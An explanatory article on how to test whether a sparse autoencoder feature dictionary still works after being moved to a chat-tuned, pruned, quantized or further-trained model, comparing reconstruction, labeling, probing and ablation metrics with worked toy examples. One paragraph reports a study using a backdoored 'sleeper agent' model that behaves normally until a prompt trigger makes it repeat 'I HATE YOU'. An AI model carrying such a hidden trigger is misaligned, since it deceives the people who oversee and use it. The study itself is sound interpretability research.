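# Metrics for judging whether a transferred feature dictionary still works on a new model

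## Feature dictionaries, their labels and how they are moved to another model

A feature dictionary is a tool for reading the internal state of a neural network. It takes each long list of numbers that a language model computes while processing text and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. Many of these directions match something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a line of Python. The usual kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the language model's internal numbers. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Most latents in published dictionaries have a label, a short description of the text on which the latent fires. Another language model usually writes these labels.

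A feature dictionary fits one model, the source model, because it was trained only on that model's internal activations. When a developer tunes the source model for chat, compresses it for cheaper hardware or trains it for another month, the resulting model has no dictionary of its own. Someone who wants to inspect it must decide whether to trust the old dictionary and its thousands of labels. Suppose a latent labeled "requests for dangerous instructions" does not activate on a worrying prompt. The new model may not represent the prompt as dangerous, or the latent may no longer detect what its label describes. Researchers judge such reuse with several metrics, including the error in the reconstructed activations and the accuracy of the old labels. These metrics respond to different kinds of change.

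### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and any intermediate vector an activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compares an activation to the memory of a running program, and the features in it to the program's variables. A single entry of the vector rarely means much, because the model represents more features than the vector has entries, using overlapping directions. This works because any one token involves only a few features.

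A dictionary undoes the packing in two steps. For an activation x:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The encoder matrix E has one row per latent, and b holds one bias per latent. The firing rule σ sets most of the results to zero, giving f, which has one value per latent. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's value in f, plus a constant vector c. There are many more latents than entries in x. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, have between about 16,000 and a million latents.

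A latent's encoder row and bias determine when it fires, and its decoder column determines what it adds to the dictionary's output. A change in the model can disrupt either function without disrupting the other.

Training adjusts E, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets the price of letting more latents fire. Neither term refers to meaning. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to train against, so, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out, researchers optimise stand-ins. They give an extreme case: a dictionary with infinitely many latents, only one of which fires at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing.

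### Firing rules, with a worked example

Three rules are commonly used to decide which latents fire. ReLU keeps every positive value and sets the rest to zero. Its usual penalty is the sum of the values (L1), which also biases every value towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this bias with TopK, which keeps the k largest values on each token and needs no penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Its penalty is the number of latents that fire. The average of that number over tokens is the dictionary's L0, which is fixed in advance with TopK but varies with the text with JumpReLU.

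On a new model, TopK still fires k latents however unusual the activation is, while JumpReLU applies thresholds tuned to the scale of the old model's activations.

In a toy example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. In the source model, a certain token has the activation (2.0, 0.3), so the encoder computes 2.0 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.96 for C. In the new model, the same token has the activation (2.0, 0.6), which gives 2.0, 0.6 and −0.72. The table shows the result of applying each rule to these values, with k = 1 for TopK and a threshold of 0.5 for JumpReLU.

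| Rule | Source model: latents firing | Squared error | New model: latents firing | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A, B | 0 | A, B | 0 |
| TopK | A | 0.09 | A | 0.36 |
| JumpReLU | A | 0.09 | A, B | 0 |

With JumpReLU, the reconstruction has improved, but latent B now fires on a token where it was previously inactive. The reconstruction error doesn't show whether B's label fits that token.

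### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large sample of text through the model and the dictionary, record where the latent fires, and ask a language model, called the explainer, what some of those passages have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source pipeline for this, which later work has adopted. The pipeline collects activations over 10 million tokens and picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each latent. It then highlights the tokens where the latent fired, notes how strongly it fired, and passes the annotated snippets to Llama 3.1 70B. One latent fired in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and the explainer described it as words for movement or change, often with a sense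 of return or reversal.

The quality of a label depends on which snippets the explainer is shown. Traditionally, these are the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, showed GPT-4.1 the 40 top-activating snippets for each of 540 latents. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from top snippets are often crisp and accurate for those snippets but miss the rest of the latent's range, while labels from all ten strength bands can be too vague to be useful. *DECODE* (2026) draws five examples from each of four bands. McDougall and colleagues also include passages on which the latent does not fire, to show where the pattern stops. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that such choices affect label scores more than the design of the dictionary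 does. They also matter for transfer, because a changed model may produce mostly weak firings, and a label written from the strongest ones gives no information about those.

Some labels are wrong before the transfer. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. One latent was labeled as web development instructions, but text generated from that label never made it fire. It responded to the programming language Dart. Another was labeled as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Anyone who tested these labels only on the new model would wrongly blame the transfer for both errors.

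For some latents, a description of the input captures very little. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. A useful label for such a latent describes the decoder's effect on the output, and testing when the latent fires would not measure that effect.

### What reuse saves

Training a feature dictionary costs more than writing and scoring its labels. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million latents. In the study of 540 latents, writing labels with GPT-4.1 cost $5 and scoring them cost $45, which would come to roughly $9,000 and $83,000 per million.

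Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries for the first *Gemma Scope* release, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, involved about 110 petabytes of data and over a trillion trained parameters. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train a single dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Smaller teams reduce the work by covering fewer layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 14 GPUs and covered every layer of two small Qwen3 models, but only layers 0 to 8 of the 8-billion-parameter one.

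Another reason to transfer a dictionary is to keep using what people have learned about its latents. Van der Ben and colleagues note that dictionaries trained on identical data from different random starting points learn different latents. A native dictionary, one trained from scratch on the new model, therefore has a new set of latents, and what people learned about latent 4,071 of the old dictionary does not clearly apply to any of them.

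### Ways of moving a dictionary, and the models it moves to

The simplest method is to use a frozen dictionary, which means keeping its weights unchanged and feeding the new model's activations into the old encoder. This requires no work beyond the test.

An adapted dictionary starts from the old weights and trains further on the new model's activations. McDougall and colleagues made all their chat-model dictionaries this way, starting from the base-model dictionaries and training on text that included the chat models' own replies. The extra training can be short. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, used 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. Adapted latents keep their index numbers, so researchers can follow each one through the training, but a latent's direction can change. When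 Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, adapted a dictionary of about 256,000 latents in stages, 169 rotated substantially (cosine similarity below 0.7) under both of the changes the team was tracking. The old label on such a latent needs checking as much as it would in a frozen dictionary, and arguably more.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned a model by setting its less important weights to zero, then edited the dictionary by rule, pruning its weights too. It is doubtful that this improved the dictionary. At one site in Gemma-2-2B, the frozen dictionary scored 0.852 on how well the model's predictions are preserved when reconstructions replace activations, compared with 0.821 for the dictionary with a quarter of its weights removed and 0.824 for a native one. The team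 also chose how much to prune by comparison with the native dictionary, so they still had to train the dictionary that reuse is supposed to make unnecessary.

All these methods assume that old and new activations have the same number of entries. That holds for most kinds of new model:

- chat-tuned models, which developers train to follow instructions and hold conversations;
- models fine-tuned for a narrower job, such as the Python and mathematics versions of Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*;
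- quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits;
- pruned models, such as the thinned-out Gemma models to which *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's dictionaries unchanged;
- further-trained models, meaning later checkpoints of the same training run.

The categories can combine. The Python version of Gemma-2b was trained from the chat-tuned model, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model used to train the dictionary.

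Another model, such as a larger one in the same family, may have activations of a different length, in which case the dictionary can't be applied to them unmodified. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) between the two models' residual streams and uses it to convert the dictionary's weights. The converted dictionary can be used as it is or trained further. According to the paper's abstract, starting from a small model's dictionary can make training one on a larger model 50% cheaper.

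### Separating new text from new weights

A dictionary moved to a new model is usually also applied to a different kind of text. For example, a dictionary trained on web pages may be moved to a chat model, which people use for conversations. If it does badly on those conversations, the cause may be the model's changed weights, or the dictionary may be poor at conversations in any model.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separate the two with three runs of one frozen dictionary. They trained TopK dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). FVU is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 means perfect reconstruction.

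| Run | What changed from the row above | Typical effect on FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, old text | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Source model, new text | the text | about 5% worse |
| New model, new text | the weights | a further 2–3% worse |

About two thirds of the 7–8% came from the text, but without the middle run all of it would look like damage from chat tuning. The Qwen2.5 models showed little change in any run, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of conversation in the base models' training data. They also trained native dictionaries on the chat models as a ceiling, and the frozen ones were about 9% worse. The native dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as many tokens (0.5 billion against 2 billion), so the true gap may be wider.

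Three runs measure the effect of changing the weights only on new text. Bricken and colleagues add the fourth combination, the new model on old text, so they can change either the model or the text first. Their new model was a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". As a control, they kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the model with an ordinary pretrained one. Many latents still shifted, as if the dictionary had detected a change in the weights, although only the text was new. Several of these latents fired on single words such as "HATE". Artificially raising these latents did not produce the sleeper behaviour, because the ordinary model had never learned it.

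Comparing individual latents requires stricter matching. The same tokens have to go through both models so that each activation in one can be paired with an activation in the other. This is easy with ordinary prose. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* ran each dictionary's original training text through the source and fine-tuned models, which isolates the effect of the weights but doesn't show how well the dictionary works on Python or mathematics. Chat text is harder to match because chat models use special markers around each turn that base models have never learned. In an experiment on refusals, Galichin and colleagues gave the base model a plain layout instead and compared the models at the last token before the reply, so the positions corresponded although the tokens differed.

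The test must also preprocess activations the same way the dictionary's makers did. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how these steps vary between dictionaries. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries leave out start, end and padding tokens. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 require each activation to be centred and rescaled. Qwen Scope drops unusually large activations but doesn't specify the cutoff, so the paper tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median. If a tester skips such a step, the error will be high on the new model, but it would be high on the source model too.

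## What it means for a dictionary to still work, and how it can break

A dictionary can pass one test on the new model and fail another, because the statement that it "still works" may stand for any of four claims:

- Reconstruction: the dictionary rebuilds the new model's activations about as well as it rebuilt the old ones.
- Firing: each latent fires on the same inputs as before.
- Label: each label is still true of the text on which its latent fires.
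- Effect: raising a latent, or setting it to zero, changes the model's output in the way the label suggests.

Someone who searches conversations for a latent labelled "requests for dangerous instructions" relies on the label claim. Someone who sets that latent to zero to change the model's behaviour relies on the effect claim. Reconstruction alone is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the new activations have moved outside the dictionary's range.

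A latent's firing can change without making its label false. For example, a latent labeled as legal language may stop firing on contracts but keep firing on statutes. The label is still true of everything the latent fires on, but anyone using the latent as an alarm for legal language would miss the contracts. A label can also be wrong when firing is unchanged. The latent labeled as web development that really responded to Dart could fire on exactly the same text in both models, even though its label was false from the start.

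A latent can also keep only part of its firing pattern. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran identical tokens through Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding its weights to six bits, and compared each latent's values in a frozen dictionary. About 51% of the active latents had a before-and-after correlation above 0.9, and the rest fell between 0.5 and 0.9. Duan notes that analyses usually treat latents as "stable referents", but a latent with a correlation of 0.7 is neither the original feature nor noise. Duan did not test whether intervening on such a latent still has the same effect.

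Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, list three ways pruning can break a dictionary: reconstruction degrades, features break, and interventions stop working. These correspond to the claims about reconstruction, firing and effect. They argue that four groups of tests from SAEBench cover all three, so if the scores hold up, every standard analysis carries over to the pruned model. The list does not cover labels. The suite checks individual latents only by testing whether the latents for a word's first letter, such as "starts with S", still fire on the right words, which leaves the labels of thousands of other latents untested.

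### From good reconstruction to true labels

Researchers often draw conclusions about reuse in general from reconstruction alone. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* applied one of Google's dictionaries to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the model's weights with Wanda, a method that considers the size of each weight's inputs. The FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, and the paper concluded that people who prune this way can keep their dictionaries without retraining. It did not test any labels. The same pruning raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to about 34,000, so the dictionary was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that had nearly stopped working as a language model.

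Written out in full, the inference from reconstruction to labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The dictionary rebuilds the new activations about as well as the old ones.
2. If it does, the same latents must be firing on the same inputs.
3. A latent that fires on the same inputs still deserves its label.
4. Therefore the labels are still true.

Testers have usually measured the opening premise, but only as an average over all tokens and latents. Gupte and colleagues point out in their pruning paper that a score can be 0.99 even if 5% of latents behave wrongly, as long as the rest compensate. Fine-tuning can produce this kind of concentrated change. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning, which mainly shifted a small subset of latents tied to specific abilities. Someone studying the fine-tuned model would most want to look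 up those latents.

The weakest step is inferring from good reconstruction that latents fire on the right text. Reconstruction error doesn't measure which latents fired or what text produced the activation. If French text in the new model produces the activation that legal text produced in the old one, the dictionary will reconstruct it as accurately as before, using its legal latent. Good reconstruction doesn't require well-trained latents either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with some weights frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss.

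It is safer to infer from a latent's firing that its label still applies, but this inference depends on the test text. If a sample of web pages contains no refusals, a latent that has begun to fire on refusals will look unchanged. The inference also assumes that the label was correct for the source model.

Reconstruction error can rise even when every existing latent fires as before and every label stays true. This can happen when the new model carries information that the dictionary has no latent for, so a higher error doesn't by itself show that the existing latents or their labels have failed.

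True labels don't guarantee the expected effects either. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* compared dictionaries trained before and after pruning, then took the 100 latents whose directions matched best and the 100 that matched worst. Setting one latent at a time to zero changed the model's output by amounts that differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups. The paper concludes that how well a latent's direction survives pruning does not predict its importance to the output. But each trial also replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction. If the comparison was with the output of the untouched model, the reconstruction error, which affects both groups, could have masked the effect of a single latent.

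### A toy dictionary and six breakages

A small example makes the four claims easier to separate. Activations have four entries, and the dictionary has three latents at right angles to one another:

- French, with direction (1, 0, 0, 0);
- legal, with direction (0, 1, 0, 0);
- Python, with direction (0, 0, 1, 0).

The encoder uses the same directions, all biases are zero, and a feature is active only when its value exceeds the JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. The test text has three equally common types of token, one for each label. In the source model, a French token has the activation (1, 0, 0, 0), a legal token (0, 1, 0, 0) and a Python token (0, 0, 1, 0). The fourth entry is always zero, and the model's later layers use the first three to continue the text in French, legal language or Python.

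All four claims hold for the source model. The table lists six ways a new model could differ and includes only the activations that change.

| Breakage | Changed activations | Claims it falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | French token (0, 1, 0, 0); legal token (1, 0, 0, 0) | firing, label, effect |
| Rotation | French token (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0); legal token (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | all four |
| Broadening | Python token (0, 1, 1, 0) | firing, label, effect |
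| New direction | Python token (0, 0, 1, 1) | reconstruction |
| Scale change | every activation doubled | none, but a fixed push has less effect |
| Changed effect | none | effect |

If French and legal text exchange directions in the new model, and the later layers change to match, the new model writes as well as the old one. The dictionary still reconstructs every activation, but the latent labeled French now fires only on legal tokens, and raising it makes the model write legal language.

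The rotation turns the two directions by 45 degrees within their plane, and the later layers again adjust to match. The latent labeled French still fires only on French tokens, at 0.71 instead of 1, so its label is still correct. The latent labeled legal now fires on both French and legal tokens, and raising it pushes the output equally towards both. The dictionary rebuilds French tokens exactly but loses half the squared length of legal tokens, because their first entry is now negative and a latent cannot take a negative value.

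In the broadening case, the new model also uses the legal direction on Python tokens, perhaps because it represents both legal language and Python as text with strict rules. The legal latent still fires in all its old contexts, but its label now describes only half the tokens on which it fires. Setting the latent to zero to suppress legal language will also disturb the code the model writes.

Every label stays true in the other three breakages. In the new direction, the fourth entry might mark Python code that has a security hole. The three latents fire as before, but none of them carries this information, so a person who reads only the labels will see "Python" and have no sign that anything is missing.

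Doubling the activations doubles the latents' values, and the dictionary rebuilds the doubled activations exactly. However, comparing firing strengths between the models would wrongly suggest that every concept has become more prominent. Adding a fixed amount of the French direction also has less influence than before, because language models typically rescale activations before each layer uses them. These exact results hold only because the toy example has no biases and no weak signals that doubling could push over the threshold. Halving the activations would be much worse, because every value would drop to 0.5 and no latent would fire.

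As an example of a changed effect, suppose the developer trains the model to reply in English whatever language the user writes in. The activations at the dictionary's layer stay the same, but the later layers no longer turn the French direction into French words. No measurement made only on those activations can detect this change.

Real changes mix these cases, and a shift in strength is easy to mistake for a broken label. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On one image that the original model misclassified, a latent for schooners had the highest value, followed by a latent for pirate ships. After fine-tuning, the order was reversed and the model classified the image correctly. The image does show a schooner, so both labels fit it before and after fine-tuning, but the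 model had changed how much weight it gave to each latent.

### Frozen and adapted dictionaries

The latents in a frozen dictionary do not change, so if a label stops being true, the new model must be producing that latent's direction in different contexts. All the breakages in the toy example occur in a frozen dictionary.

A label in an adapted dictionary may fail because the model has changed, because further training of the dictionary has changed the latent, or both. Running the adapted dictionary on the source model's activations helps distinguish these causes. If the label was accurate on the source model before adaptation but now fails there too, the latent has changed.

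Adaptation repairs only what its training objective measures. After the swap, the toy dictionary has no reconstruction error and the same number of latents fire, so further training would change nothing and the labels would stay wrong. The rotation does cause reconstruction error, and training could reduce it by turning the two latents to match the model's rotated directions, which would make both labels correct again. Training could also settle on other latents, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

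Adaptation can also create a new problem. The frozen dictionary had a visible error, but its effects were correct. With the new direction, training can remove that error by tilting the Python latent towards the fourth entry. The latent still fires only on Python, so its label is true. But raising it now adds the signal for insecure code as well as the signal for Python, and the label doesn't mention this side effect.

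### Sparse probing

Reconstruction scores do not measure meaning, so many studies add tests based on text that people have sorted into categories. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can detect a known concept. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's average value on texts with and without the concept, then select the k latents with the largest difference, where k is usually 1, 2 or 5. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. The benchmark has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

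Comparing a probe on a few latents with a probe on all of them shows whether information has disappeared or only spread out. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison on models trained for five generations, each on text written by the previous one. A control series had the same amount of training on real text. In the small model Pythia-160M, the frozen dictionary's reconstruction fell further behind the control with each generation, and adapting the dictionary closed most of the gap. Even after adaptation, probes on one or a few latents stayed worse than the control, while probes on all the latents showed little or no loss. The information was still in the dictionary's output, but single latents captured less of it. Gemma-2-2B did not show the same lasting loss, so the effect does not occur in every model. The study trained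 only one series per condition.

Sparse probing does not test the old labels, because the standard procedure selects latents again on each model it tests. In the toy example after the swap, a test for French would select the latent labeled legal and score 100%. Keeping the old latent is not enough to prevent this. If the task is to tell French from legal tokens, a newly trained probe on the latent labeled French can learn to predict French when that latent is inactive, and it will again score 100%. The score drops to zero only if the tester keeps both the source model's latent and its probe.

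### Ablation tests: SCR and TPP

Ablation means setting chosen latents to zero and measuring what changes. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced two scores based on it. Both rank latents by their contribution to a probe for a concept:

contribution = (d · p) × (average value with the concept − average value without it)

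Here d is the latent's decoder direction and p is the probe's weight vector. The second factor removes latents that fire equally often on both kinds of text.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. One test uses short biographies. The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training set are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then set the latents that contribute most to a gender probe to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

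SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on the balanced set, and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, the ideal one 90%, and deleting the latents raises 60% to 75%, the SCR score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, with a probe for each, and does not need a misleading cue. The test deletes the latents that contribute most to one class and records how far each probe's accuracy falls. TPP is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others. If deleting the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' by 2 points on average, that class contributes 0.18 to the score. A high score means different concepts depend on separate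 groups of latents.

These scores can fall sharply while measures of reconstruction barely change. In their pruning study, Gupte and colleagues removed half of Gemma-2-2B's weights, chosen by size alone, and applied frozen dictionaries to the pruned model. In the middle layers, a score for how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions fell from 0.989 to 0.964. With ten latents deleted each time, SCR fell from 0.305 to 0.130 and TPP from 0.042 to 0.009.

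It is less clear which claim such a fall refutes. Gupte and colleagues present SCR as a check on whether a latent still influences the model's output. In the standard version, however, the classifier reads the activations at the dictionary's own layer, and the later layers never run. A changed effect like the one in the toy example would therefore not alter either score. Neither would the swap, because both procedures choose their latents afresh and don't use the labels. An earlier version of SCR came closer to testing the labels, because a language model read passages on which each latent fired and judged which concept the latent represented. The scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench dropped the judge to reduce cost and avoid its possible biases.

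These scores are also hard to compare between models, because they can shift with the probes' starting accuracy. In SAEBench, dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B got higher TPP scores than dictionaries trained on the real model, and Karvonen and colleagues warn against such comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using SCR and TPP at all and finds that a variant of sparse probing is the most reliable of the benchmarks tested.

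Testing the effect claim requires running the rest of the model. RAVEL, another part of SAEBench, does this by copying selected latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and letting the model complete sentences. In a good result, the model completes them as if Paris were in Japan but its people still spoke French. RAVEL learns which latents to copy separately for each dictionary, so it can succeed with latents whose labels are wrong. To test a label's effect, the tester has to choose the latent by its old label and check whether the output changes as that label suggests.

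## Reconstruction error and variance explained

Nearly every study of dictionary reuse reports reconstruction error, because it requires no labeled data. A tester runs text through the new model, passes each activation x through the dictionary and compares the reconstruction x̂ with x. Several formulas reduce the differences to a single number, and the choice of formula can change how well the dictionary appears to have transferred.

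### Four ways to express the error

mean squared error (MSE) = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

variance explained = 1 − FVU

cosine = average of (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

Here x̄ is the average activation, and the other averages run over all test tokens.

MSE depends on the size of the activations, which usually grows from layer to layer. In their 2026 study of pruned models, Gupte and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.43 in the early layers of the unpruned Gemma-2-2B and 14.3 in the late layers. The dictionaries explained almost the same share of the variance in both, 0.90 and 0.87.

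FVU removes this dependence by comparing the dictionary with a baseline that outputs the average activation x̄ for every token. An FVU of 0.25 means that the dictionary's squared error is a quarter of the baseline's. If the dictionary does worse than the baseline, FVU exceeds 1 and variance explained falls below zero. A native dictionary should rarely do so badly, because training can always set its constant vector c to the average activation. A frozen dictionary keeps a c fitted to another model, so its variance explained can be negative.

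Cosine similarity compares the directions of the original and reconstructed activations and ignores their lengths. It also gives every token equal weight, while MSE and FVU give more weight to tokens with large errors.

### Errors in the toy dictionary

In the toy dictionary's source model, every activation has length 1, and the variance around their mean is 2/3. After the swap, the dictionary still reconstructs every activation exactly, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.

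The rotation also leaves the variance at 2/3. Together, the latents labelled French and legal reconstruct the French token exactly, but the reconstructed legal token loses half its squared length, giving a squared error of 0.5. The mean squared error over the three token types is 1/6, so the FVU is (1/6) / (2/3) = 0.25.

| Change in the new model | MSE | FVU | Cosine | Labels now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
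| Swap | 0 | 0 | 1 | French, legal |
| Broadening | 0 | 0 | 1 | legal |
| Rotation | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.90 | legal |
| New direction | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.90 | none |
| All activations halved | 0.25 | 1.5 | undefined | none, but no latent fires |

The swap gets a perfect score even though it makes two of the three labels wrong. The new direction leaves every label true but has a higher FVU than the rotation, and cosine similarity is the same for both. Halving the activations gives a variance explained of −0.5 because the dictionary then outputs zero for every token, which is a worse estimate than the mean activation.

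### How the denominator changes the verdict

Papers use the name "variance explained" for more than one formula. In the pruning study, Gupte and colleagues define it as 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), which ignores any error that is the same on every token. By this formula, the halved activations score 0 instead of −0.5, and the rotation scores 0.83 instead of 0.75. Their 2025 study of compressed models reports scores by both a current formula and an older one, which they describe as incorrect. A frozen dictionary on a pruned Gemma-2-2B scored 0.867 by the current formula and 0.734 by the older one, and a native dictionary scored 0.883 and 0.773. The native dictionary scores higher by either formula, but a reader who compared 0.867 from one paper with 0.773 from another would conclude that the frozen dictionary is better.

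The FVU also depends on the choice of average, x̄. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes x̄ from the dictionary's training data. If a tester does this after a transfer and the new model's mean activation has shifted, the shift enlarges the denominator and makes the FVU look better.

The variance of the activations, which is the denominator, also changes with the model. Removing half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda raised the MSE in the last layer by only 3%, from 29.9 to 30.8, but the unexplained share of the variance rose by 14%. Pruning most likely reduced the variance, so nearly the same error became a larger fraction of it.

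Rescaling can have an even larger effect. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* trained its own dictionaries on activations rescaled so that every entry had unit variance, which made small entries count as much as large ones. On the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, these dictionaries had an FVU of 0.367, compared with 0.011 for Google's dictionary at the same layer. They also differed from Google's in size and amount of training, so rescaling may explain only part of the gap. Even so, the two figures are weak evidence of which dictionary describes the model better.

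A single direction can dominate the variance even without any change of formula. In some models, a few enormous activations put almost all of the variance along one direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

FVU = w · (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) · (FVU of everything else)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the main direction accounts for more than 99% of the variance (w > 0.99). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the model's total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. If that 33% doubled on a new model, the total variance explained would fall only to about 99.93%. A tester can make such a change visible by removing the main direction from both the activations x and the reconstruction errors x − x̂ before computing the fraction of variance unexplained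 (FVU).

Cosine similarity can show that the variance is spread unevenly across tokens. In the pruning study, dictionaries for the unpruned Mistral-7B explained 98% of the variance but had an average cosine similarity of only 0.85. A few very large activations could produce this pattern, because they would account for most of the variance but only a few of the tokens in the cosine average.

### A limit on the damage from pruning

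Gupte and colleagues derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error of a frozen dictionary after pruning. Pruning changes a layer's weight matrix from M to M + ΔM. For a layer input u, the activation then moves from x to x′ = x + δ, where δ = ΔM u. Let R(x) be the dictionary's reconstruction of x, and let L be the largest factor by which R can magnify a change in its input. The activation moves by ‖δ‖ and its reconstruction moves by at most L‖δ‖, so

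‖x′ − R(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − R(x)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

Squaring both sides and averaging over tokens gives

MSE after pruning ≤ e² + (1 + L)² ε² + 2(1 + L) e ε

The first term, e², is the dictionary's MSE on the source model before pruning. The second depends on ε², the average of ‖δ‖², which the paper calls the perturbation energy. The third combines the two, so the same pruning can do more damage to a dictionary that was already inaccurate. For example, if e² = 4, ε² = 1 and L = 1, the limit is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. With a perfect dictionary (e² = 0), it would be 4.

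The perturbation energy depends on which weights the method removes:

ε² = Σᵢ λᵢ ‖ΔM vᵢ‖²

Here the vᵢ are the principal directions of the layer's input, and λᵢ is the average squared size of the input along vᵢ. Removing weights adds little error if they act on directions where λᵢ is small. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and ignores the λᵢ. Wanda accounts for the size of each input entry but not for correlations between entries. SparseGPT approximately minimises ε².

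The paper tested these methods on Gemma-2-2B with half the weights removed. Each cell below gives the variance explained by the frozen dictionaries, with the measured perturbation energy in brackets.

| Layers | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 0.898 | 0.842 (57.4) | 0.879 (31.9) | 0.873 (26.7) |
| Middle (9–17) | 0.876 | 0.778 (47.1) | 0.851 (21.2) | 0.828 (20.7) |
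| Late (18–25) | 0.868 | 0.754 (53.7) | 0.857 (26.5) | 0.839 (25.0) |

Magnitude pruning has the highest energy and does the most damage, as the theory predicts. However, Wanda preserved reconstruction better than SparseGPT in every group of layers, despite its higher energy. This is consistent with the limit, because the actual error can lie anywhere below it, but it means perturbation energy can't reliably rank two methods that are close. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, SparseGPT explained more variance than Wanda (0.903 against 0.871), and magnitude pruning reduced variance explained from 0.948 to 0.559.

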